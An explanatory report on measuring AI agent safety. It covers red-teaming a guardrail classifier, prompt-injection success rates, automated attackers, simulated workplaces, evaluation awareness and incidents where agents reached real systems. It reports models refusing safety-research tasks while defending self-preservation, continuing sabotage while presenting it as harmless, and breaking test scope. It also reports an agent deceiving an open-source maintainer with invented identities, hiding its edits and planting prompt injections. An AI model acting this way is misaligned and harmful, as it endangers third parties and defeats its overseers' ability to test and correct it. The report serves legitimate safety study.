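Anthropic also asked Apollo Research to attack the classifier. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Some were attempts to leak data, and others covered a wider range of failures and threats to safety. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had worked. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public.

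Apollo tested the new version of the classifier on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

The result on the withheld attacks is more useful, because the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic used to make the repair. If the classifier had originally missed 12 per cent of the withheld attacks too, it would have missed nearly 8 per cent of them after the repair. That is still a clear improvement and good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it saw. But the withheld attacks came from the same team in the same pilot, so a different team might have found weaknesses that the repair didn't fix.

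Anthropic warns against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's failures and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Real misbehaviour may still be harder for the classifier to recognise than an obvious attack, even a more malicious one. In Anthropic's early test, the classifier missed three times as large a share of real overeager actions as of synthetic leaks. An overeager action can look a lot like what the user asked for, whereas sending a company's secrets to a stranger is plainly wrong.

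### No successes in 720 attempts, and a later success

Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs in which the classifier was one part of the target. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios with indirect prompt injections, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

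With auto mode and all other guardrails off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. In that case, auto mode had only about two attacks to stop, and the models' own resistance explains nearly all of the zero success rate with auto mode on. Anthropic presents the result as evidence that auto mode reduces the risk of prompt injection, but it is much stronger evidence that the models themselves resist these attacks.

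Trajectory Labs also tested GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with OpenAI's Auto-review guardrail on, a reduction of about 70 per cent. Anthropic paid for the test, but the results give stronger evidence for OpenAI's guardrail than for Anthropic's.

*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a newer model. In November, researchers ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code through 288 episodes to evaluate an experimental guardrail. The model attempted nothing unauthorised, so they couldn't tell whether the guardrail worked. To measure a guardrail, testers need either attacks that get past the model or, as in Apollo's pilot, dangerous actions they supply themselves.

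Anthropic acknowledges several limits of the Trajectory Labs test. The attacks had been tuned on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model in the comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but the attacks are weaker than ones designed to beat Opus 5 would be. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit the pattern in the Gray Swan contests, where attacks that beat a strong Claude model often worked on other companies' models. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

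The testers connected both agents to the browser through their own generic software rather than the extensions that Anthropic and OpenAI ship. Those extensions have their own safeguards, which might have stopped more attacks. They might also contain flaws that the generic software lacked, like the bug in goose's calendar tool that affected Block's exercise.

According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, an outside security researcher reported, weeks after auto mode became the default, that a targeted attack on Opus 5 in that mode had succeeded 60 to 80 per cent of the time in samples of five runs. The researcher paraphrased Anthropic's reply as saying that auto mode is a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee.

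Both results can be correct. Trajectory Labs measured how well an existing set of attacks worked on newer models, and nobody revised an attack after it failed. A targeted attacker chooses one product and keeps changing the attack until something works. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Repeating a scenario helps to show whether the agent resists it reliably, but not how the agent would handle a different one.

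The later rate of 60 to 80 per cent also needs careful reading, because it represents three or four successes in only five runs. It measures how reliably the attack worked once it had been developed and leaves out the time and failed drafts that came before, so it does not estimate how often attackers in general would succeed. It does show that the product could be hijacked, despite the earlier rate of zero.

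OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution about the company's alignment tests. A week after publishing the card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Anthropic's reply is consistent with its tests, which compared auto mode with typical users who click through permission requests. A guardrail can be safer than an inattentive person without stopping a skilled attacker. The reply is harder to reconcile with making auto mode the default for everyone. Anthropic originally recommended auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, and said it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action. The tester study suggests that such careful people are rare, which is a reasonable argument for the default. But they, and anyone whose machine holds something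 worth stealing, would still be better protected if they also isolated the agent from the rest of the computer. Anthropic describes that option as safe but laborious to maintain.

### Browser agents with and without guardrails

Browser agents constantly read untrusted text from websites. Some system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, give success rates for attacks on browser agents both with and without guardrails. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios when auto mode's protections were on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Without those protections, the attack success rate was 3.7 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.93 per cent for Sonnet 5. A firm building a browser agent without guardrails might therefore have been safer with Sonnet 5, but would probably have chosen Opus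 5 if it had seen only the score with protections on.

The choice of attacks matters at least as much as the choice of model. Trajectory Labs also attacked Opus 5 without guardrails. Even if both successes in that test were against Opus 5, the success rate against it would have been 0.28 per cent, about a thirteenth of the rate in the system card.

The same model can also resist attacks much better in one setting than in another. In February 2026, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed, even without guardrails, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's system card. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without guardrails and 57.1 per cent with them. Guardrails may therefore offer much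 less protection against an attacker who can keep trying than against a single attempt.

Anthropic's models improved quickly after that. *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives a single-attempt attack success rate of about 0.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview in similar tests without extended reasoning, compared with 20 per cent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported that, in its tests of agents' safety, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. In a general test by Gray Swan that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, according to The Decoder.

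This progress does not necessarily extend to other parts of alignment. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection. But in the company's automated audit, it showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than the older Opus 5 and was somewhat more likely to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

OpenAI's figures have also improved, but more slowly. In tests from August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99 per cent robustness to direct attacks and 97.13 per cent to indirect ones, which are failure rates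 of 0.01 and 2.87 per cent. If OpenAI used the same test both times, the indirect failure rate fell by about a quarter. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

TechRepublic stresses that these percentages are shares of attack attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, not the chance that a customer will suffer a breach. They also depend on who wrote the attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 3.77 per cent in OpenAI's test, but 19.03 per cent when Trajectory Labs tested it with full access in Codex. The two tests used different tools as well as different attacks, so neither figure is the model's true rate.

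Newer models are not always more resistant to jailbreaks. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, it reported that their resistance had worsened during development and that it had adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which makes good results on tests of unprompted behaviour harder to trust.

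Google's early 2026 models did much worse than Anthropic's on a benchmark drawn from the first Gray Swan agent contest. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports attack success rates of up to 75.6 per cent against Gemini models when attackers had 100 attempts, compared with 4.8 per cent against Mythos Preview. Gemini 4 seems considerably more resistant, judging by the agent-swarm experiments, although those used different attacks.

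### OpenAI's attacks on its own browser agent

A single round of testing soon goes out of date, because attackers find new methods and developers keep changing the product. Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code in July 2026, and by 12 November the current version was 2.1.322. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attempt to keep up by constantly attacking Atlas, a browser whose agent can click, type and read pages in the user's accounts.

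OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. Before settling on an attack, the model can try a draft in a simulator, which returns all the reasoning and actions the agent would have produced. The model then revises the draft and tries again. Outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its model will find weaknesses first.

The attacker found methods that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in external reports. It could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

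When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent against it and uses the record of the attack to improve monitoring and other guardrails. In December 2025, it released a retrained model and stronger guardrails together in response to one such discovery. OpenAI also feeds methods it sees real attackers use into this process.

This approach imitates a persistent opponent better than a fixed list of attacks does, and it can be used to repair both the model and the software around it. However, OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the December update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became. Even with those rates, they couldn't have separated the effect of the retraining from that of the new guardrails. The agent may also mostly learn to resist this particular attacker, since the PIPETTE experiments suggest that automated attackers can get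 stuck on a few techniques. Regular tests by an outside team, using attacks that OpenAI never trained on, would show whether the agent also resists other attacks.

OpenAI said prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. Seven months later, The Decoder suggested in a headline that Opus 5 might have solved it for browsers. The later successful attack on Claude Code doesn't directly contradict the browser result, because it involved a different product, but it makes OpenAI's more cautious view seem more reliable.

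OpenAI also relies on the user as a final safeguard. Atlas asks for confirmation before some consequential actions, such as sending an email or buying something, and OpenAI advises users to check these requests carefully. Anthropic's testers show that such advice may achieve little when requests are constant. People may check requests more carefully when an agent interrupts them less often and about more important things. Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many who reject a plan probably want a different one rather than suspect danger, but their rejections at least suggest that they read it.

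## Simulated workplaces that test what a model does unprovoked

Records of real use reveal an agent's misbehaviour only after it has affected a customer. To find it sooner, testers can build an imitation workplace, give the model a job and watch what it does. Nobody tries to hijack the model. With the email assistant, a tester would keep the inbox free of malicious instructions and the permission list correct, ask for help with a slow negotiation, and see whether the assistant sent out the firm's confidential terms.

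Simulated workplaces test whether an agent does harm when it has the chance, rather than whether an outsider can steer it. This is closer to alignment in the narrow sense but harder to test. An attacker has a stated goal, so testers know what to look for and can collect thousands of attempts. A model left to itself may misbehave once in ten thousand tasks, or only in a situation that no tester has thought of.

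### Building the workplace

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published detailed tests of this kind, in which the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones. A model that quietly did this work badly could leave its successors with weaker limits, and the staff might not notice.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) build each task from four choices. They choose a research goal, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or better at mathematics, and an activity, such as writing training examples or summarising experiments. They also choose whether the model to be changed is the tested model itself, and whether the tested model works alone or with a user.

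The files and tools in the workplace are imaginary. The Institute built on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which a second language model writes the user's messages to the tested model and makes up whatever each tool returns. When left to improvise, the second model tended to invent suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. The researchers therefore intercepted the requests that the real Claude Code sends to Anthropic and copied Claude Code's tools and format. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the original and revised versions, it judged the revised one less test-like 74 per cent of the time.

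Every task also gives the model an opportunity to do harm. For example, a model asked to write training examples to change another model could write weak ones, so that the other model barely changes. A separate language model then grades the work, using notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in that scenario, and people review what it flags.

In a simulated workplace, unlike a real one, the model running the simulation can rewind the conversation and try another approach if the tested model refuses or suspects a test. Rewinding uncovers more behaviour but makes the results harder to count, because one run can contain a refusal in one branch and full cooperation in another. Souly and colleagues report separate figures for the last branch, for any branch and for the average across branches.

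### No confirmed sabotage and many refusals

The case study covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. The grader flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. The researchers read some of these and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the model had reasonably justified a less than ideal choice.

The researchers found it hard to tune the grader because they had no real sabotage to learn from. Reviewing flagged runs removes false alarms but can't recover sabotage that the grader missed. Planting saboteurs is one way to check for such misses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this with a different procedure, Anthropic's own audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company openly, and a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three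 and cleared two harmless models. This is good evidence that an audit can catch open sabotage, but concealed sabotage would be harder to catch.

Refusal was the more common result in the Institute's study. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined the safety-related tasks, while Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 did so much less often. In some refusals, the model defended the behaviour that the research was meant to remove, for instance by arguing that self-preservation is sometimes valid. In others, it objected to helping train itself without proper human approval, or said the change was too broad for an AI to make.

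These refusals have mixed implications for alignment. A model that refuses openly, unlike one that pretends to do the job, leaves its developer free to give the job to someone else. Asking for human approval also supports oversight. But a model that will not help make models less self-preserving is resisting a limit that its developers want. Overall, the refusal rate did not depend on whether the tested model was the one to be changed, which is some evidence against a simple motive of self-protection.

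Refusals also weaken the finding of no sabotage, because a model that declines a job has no chance to sabotage it. Sonnet 4.5 refused work outside the simulation too, when it wouldn't help one of the researchers format some text because the text described the study's scenarios.

### How a test can look real and still be recognisable

Souly and colleagues report that models could not reliably tell the Institute's simulated workplace from real use. They also report that, on a different task, models could tell the Institute's tests from real use when asked.

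The researchers took logs of their own staff using Claude Code, had a language model summarise each real task, and ran the same tasks in the simulated workplace. This produced pairs of transcripts in which the work was similar and only the setting differed. When asked which transcript came from a test, the early Opus 4.5 was right 62 per cent of the time, and most of the other models did worse than chance. The simulated users and tools evidently showed few signs of being simulated.

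The researchers then asked the Claude models, but not GPT-5, to compare the real logs with the sabotage scenarios. The Claude models identified the tests much more accurately than before. They often cited the sensitivity of the situation and the high stakes, which were less typical of the staff's ordinary coding. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes this as the difference between awareness driven by the environment and awareness driven by the task. A model may find the simulated workplace realistic but still suspect a test because of the situation the task puts it in.

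More realistic tools can't remove a clue that comes from the task itself. Souly and colleagues argue that such a clue may do little damage if real work of the same kind would look just as suspicious. A model that suspects a test in both cases would presumably behave the same way. This is reasonable, but it assumes the model has no other clue that distinguishes real work from a test. If real work looks just as suspicious, a model could also mistake it for a test. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 wrongly stated that the real people it was targeting were simulated.

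### Newer models and sabotage already begun

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) reports tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on an expanded set of 297 scenarios, in which the models worked alone throughout. None of them sabotaged research unprompted. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help, so refusals no longer explain much of their lack of sabotage.

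Finding no sabotage in 297 scenarios does not rule out rare sabotage. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of such work and each model had tried each one once, the result would be compatible at the 95 per cent level with a true rate of about 1 per cent. The tests also cover only scenarios the testers thought of, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

The Institute added a second test, in which researchers generated records of an AI sabotaging a task, cut them off at various points and presented them to the tested model as its own earlier actions. The model could then correct the damage, or at least report it, or continue the sabotage.

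Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 never did. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning and its visible output conflicted in 65 per cent of cases, typically because it presented the work as harmless. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5 to 8 per cent. The Institute does not know what caused the difference.

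These rates are hard to interpret. A language model's basic skill is to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a model that continued the sabotage may have been following a role that someone else wrote for it. The result for Opus 4.7 shows that models don't inevitably do this. The situation could also arise in practice, because one model may take over another's half-finished work. It is not known whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it, and the 7 per cent shouldn't be read as a rate of spontaneous misbehaviour.

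Models break rules much more readily when it helps them finish the job. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in every one of its tests of hacking ability. Models may hack only within a set scope in these tests, and nobody had prompted them to go beyond it. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found something similar at Google DeepMind using a testing system called Gram. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated runs, in many cases because they were overeager. Testing only for sabotage of the assigned task will miss harm that a model does in order to complete it.

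### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways, which give different results. The easiest is to search a model's written reasoning and replies for remarks about being tested. In the Institute's case study, the early Opus 4.5 made such remarks in 17.1 per cent of cases with reasoning on, and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3 per cent. These remarks don't necessarily show that the models believed they were being tested, since they often raised the possibility and then continued as if the job were real. A model that makes no such remarks may still suspect a test. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

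Developers can make this measure more useful by also applying it to real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model, compares how often the model's output expresses suspicion in tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in a jailbreak test, which suggests that the model did not distinguish most of the developer's safety tests from real use, at least judging by its output.

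Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test, which measures its ability to recognise one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts. The best result was equivalent to rating a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83 per cent of the time, or 95 per cent for transcripts of agents at work. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the possibility unprompted.

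A third approach is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity to see whether that activity differs between tests and real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such a difference in every model it examined. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) concludes from its probes that models may readily identify current tests of deception as artificial. A probe can detect that a model recognizes a test even when the model's output never mentions it, but it doesn't show that this recognition changes what the model does.

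How much recognition could lower the observed rate of misbehaviour depends on how the model uses it. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test:

observed misbehaviour = misbehaviour in real work × share of tests the model takes for real work

Suppose a model would take one in ten real opportunities for sabotage, but recognises 95 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. It would then commit sabotage in only 0.5 per cent of tests, and would have about a 23 per cent chance of showing none in 297 independent scenarios.

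Nobody has shown that a current model behaves this way, and the evidence on smaller effects is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' saying that they were being tested had only a limited effect on their behaviour. The results may differ partly because the researchers tested different behaviours. A model that merely suspects a test may have no reason to change what it does, but if it thinks the test is for deception, it can infer what the tester hopes to see.

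Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse than it normally would. When Lindner and colleagues made Gram's simulations more realistic and removed nudges towards misbehaviour, sabotage fell close to zero. Because they made both changes, the result doesn't show how much realism alone contributed. They attribute some of the original misbehaviour to role-playing, in which a model seems to act out the plot it thinks the scenario calls for.

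This supports a wider criticism of scenarios built to provoke misbehaviour. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges the objection that researchers find such behaviour by deliberately searching for it. Such a search can show that a behaviour is possible, as the Agents of Chaos exercise did for its vulnerabilities, but not how common it is.

### Replaying real work

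A developer can avoid much of the artificiality by starting from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details, and replaces the old model's last reply with one written by the new model. Graders then count the kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies.

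This method's great advantage is that OpenAI can check its forecasts once the model is in use. Across about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which would mean predicting 15 or about 7 when the true rate was 10 in 100,000 messages. The worst forecasts were off by roughly a factor of ten. OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance but made those for other models in retrospect, which is weaker evidence.

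The models also rarely classified the replays as tests. GPT-5.2 did so for 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations, compared with 5.4 per cent of actual conversations and almost 100 per cent of traditional tests. The method revealed a new fault that narrower tests might have missed, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search.

Agents are harder to replay, because a new model may run a command that the old one never ran, and letting it act on live systems could do damage. OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools. At first, a judge comparing simulated runs with real ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulator the original code repository, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some other sources, this rose to 49.5 per cent, where 50 would mean the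 judge was guessing. OpenAI then used 120,000 records of its employees' work with GPT-5.4 to test GPT-5.5 before release, and found the new model more misaligned in most categories.

Replays have the opposite weakness to the Institute's scenarios. They look realistic because they come from real work, but most real work offers little opportunity for serious harm. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It also replays only one assistant turn at a time, from work that people gave to older models. If users trust a new model with more dangerous jobs, the older conversations won't include them.

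OpenAI notes that companies usually cannot share private conversations with outside testers, so it tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, as a substitute. The average forecast from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were still accurate enough to be useful, at least for ordinary chat.

### What the GPT-6 Astra tests show about generalisation

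When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The revised system card of 9 September keeps this claim but explains more fully how the tests relate to the training and how far the results can be trusted. The relationship between tests and training matters because, as Anthropic's blackmail experiments showed, training a model on cases similar to a test can improve its score without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

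OpenAI built two of the tests after Astra had finished training. In one, the model must decide what to do after Auto-review blocks an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the model meets a barrier in its environment, such as an access error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. These are real improvements on unfamiliar tests, but 19 per cent is still high, even if the stakes were mostly low.

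A third test gives the model extremely hard hacking problems and plants a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding infrastructure. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI had not trained Astra on planted shortcuts, but it had penalised cheating in other tasks, which suggests that the effect of that training carried over to this test. However, the models reasoned about how they were being graded or monitored far more in this test than in replayed work. Astra's reasoning of this kind was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. OpenAI says that tests that prompt such reasoning can be treated like tests that the model saw in training.

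OpenAI also placed the models in simulated offices with email, messaging and sales software, where instructions were ambiguous and permissions complicated. Sol caused an unintended harmful outcome in 18.8 per cent of tasks and Astra in 3.4 per cent. With a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 8.0 per cent for Sol and 3.0 per cent for Astra. Much of Sol's apparent misalignment therefore disappeared with clearer instructions, which a firm could supply without changing the model.

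For a more realistic check, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's replies received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as using a service's secret key without permission, and Sol's received 73. But Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of these replays, against 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model did so, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. Voiced awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but the result can't rule out an effect from awareness that Astra didn't voice.

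Outside testers at Apollo Research were more cautious. They gave the models a simulated research task that might tempt them to falsify data. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

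UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research by Astra, but in a new test the model sometimes attacked outside software projects. The test simulated hard hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside projects in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases creating fake identities to deceive their developers. When the rules excluded internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Unclear rules explain much of the difference, though it is hard to see how a missing rule could authorise deceiving strangers. UK AISI reported on 28 September that Astra made these attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

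That finding complicates OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned. Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's tests of obeying restrictions, including tests built after Astra's training, but worse than earlier OpenAI models on a test that outsiders designed. Astra also often considered, sometimes correctly, that the Institute's environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it recognized that the environment was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real projects. The Institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the findings.

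### Passing and failing a test that a model can recognise

Simulated workplaces probably come closer to testing alignment than any other kind of exercise. They have no attacker, and testers can switch off the guardrails, so the results mainly show how the model responds to its instructions and opportunities. A success rate against hijackers doesn't measure this, and records of real use usually also reflect guardrails and users' choices.

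The standard objection to these tests is that a model able to recognise them could pass them all. Alignment includes how a model behaves when nobody is checking, and a test can't reproduce that condition if the model knows it is being tested. An aligned model and one waiting for a real opportunity to misbehave would then get the same score, and adding more scenarios that the model can recognise would not distinguish them.

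This objection limits what a good result can prove, but it describes current models less convincingly. To pass this way, a model would need to have a goal worth hiding, look for signs of a test unprompted, and behave well every time it found them. Current models fail many tests they could recognise. They usually fail by pursuing the assigned task too hard, often without hiding it. The objection will become stronger as models get better at recognising tests, particularly if they also stop failing them.

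Failures are therefore more informative than passes, although role-playing can also produce misleading failures. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

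None of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024 had led a company to withhold a model, so OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 shows that alignment tests can now do so. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

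## Incidents in which agents under test reached real systems

A simulated workplace can't show for certain what a model would do if the people and systems around it were real. Deliberately testing this on strangers would be irresponsible, but in 2026 several testers did it by accident. While they were measuring how well models could hack, some of the models left the exercise and attacked real companies and people.

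Most of the exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, which test a model's skill at breaking into a simulated network and retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. The challenges also set limits, such as which machines the model may attack. A model that can't find the flag within those limits has a reason to look elsewhere. So although nobody designed the challenges for this purpose, they show how a model treats a limit that obstructs its task.

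A model in a hacking challenge has less reason to suspect that anyone is studying its alignment than a model in a purpose-built alignment test, so its behavior is more informative. But the testers had told the models to hack, and the models only had to get the target right. A model that attacks the wrong target in a hacking exercise might never attack anyone while working on a firm's accounts.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

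On 28 July 2026, security staff at UK AISI noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the Institute had been comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, for 122 runs in total. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

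In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people, and attempted prompt injection by planting instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them.

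The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs. The Institute found no such actions in the remaining 44 runs, which used the other five models.

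These rates are hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public (OpenAI, 2026). An early agent's misconduct therefore made later misconduct easier. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent.

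### How much the test conditions explain

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking. The prompt listed the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, but it included no rules for using the internet and didn't forbid deceiving people. The Institute writes that it had not been clear before that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

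In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the intended limits. The error is a fair excuse for searching outside those limits, but not for inventing people to deceive a stranger. In other runs, agents broke out of the exercise even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly, so the error can't explain every incident.

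The missing prohibition doesn't fully excuse the model's actions. A human security tester with a list of target machines would know that it doesn't cover a hobbyist's software project, and alignment includes keeping to limits that people intend but don't spell out. The open internet access and missing filters explain how the model's actions reached real people, but not why it chose them.

UK AISI saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In August it also couldn't tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. It claimed only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new".

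### Replaying the attack with better information

UK AISI (2026) examined that uncertainty again in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a summary published alongside a longer technical report. Mythos 5 had called the people it attacked "personas", as though the exercise's designers had invented them. If it sincerely believed this, telling it that the people were real should have stopped the attack.

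To find out, the researchers edited one of the agent's summaries of its own work. Long-running agents write these summaries so that they can continue when their working memory fills up. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced the misleading language, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with another model simulating its tools.

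With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. But when the researchers stopped it and asked, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person once about four additions had been made. Mythos 5 could judge the attack correctly and still continue it, like the model in IBM's test that identified code as unsafe and then ran it.

The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays, which UK AISI finds concerning. But the drop from 25 to three suggests that a direct instruction restrained the model far better than facts from which it could have inferred that it should not attack.

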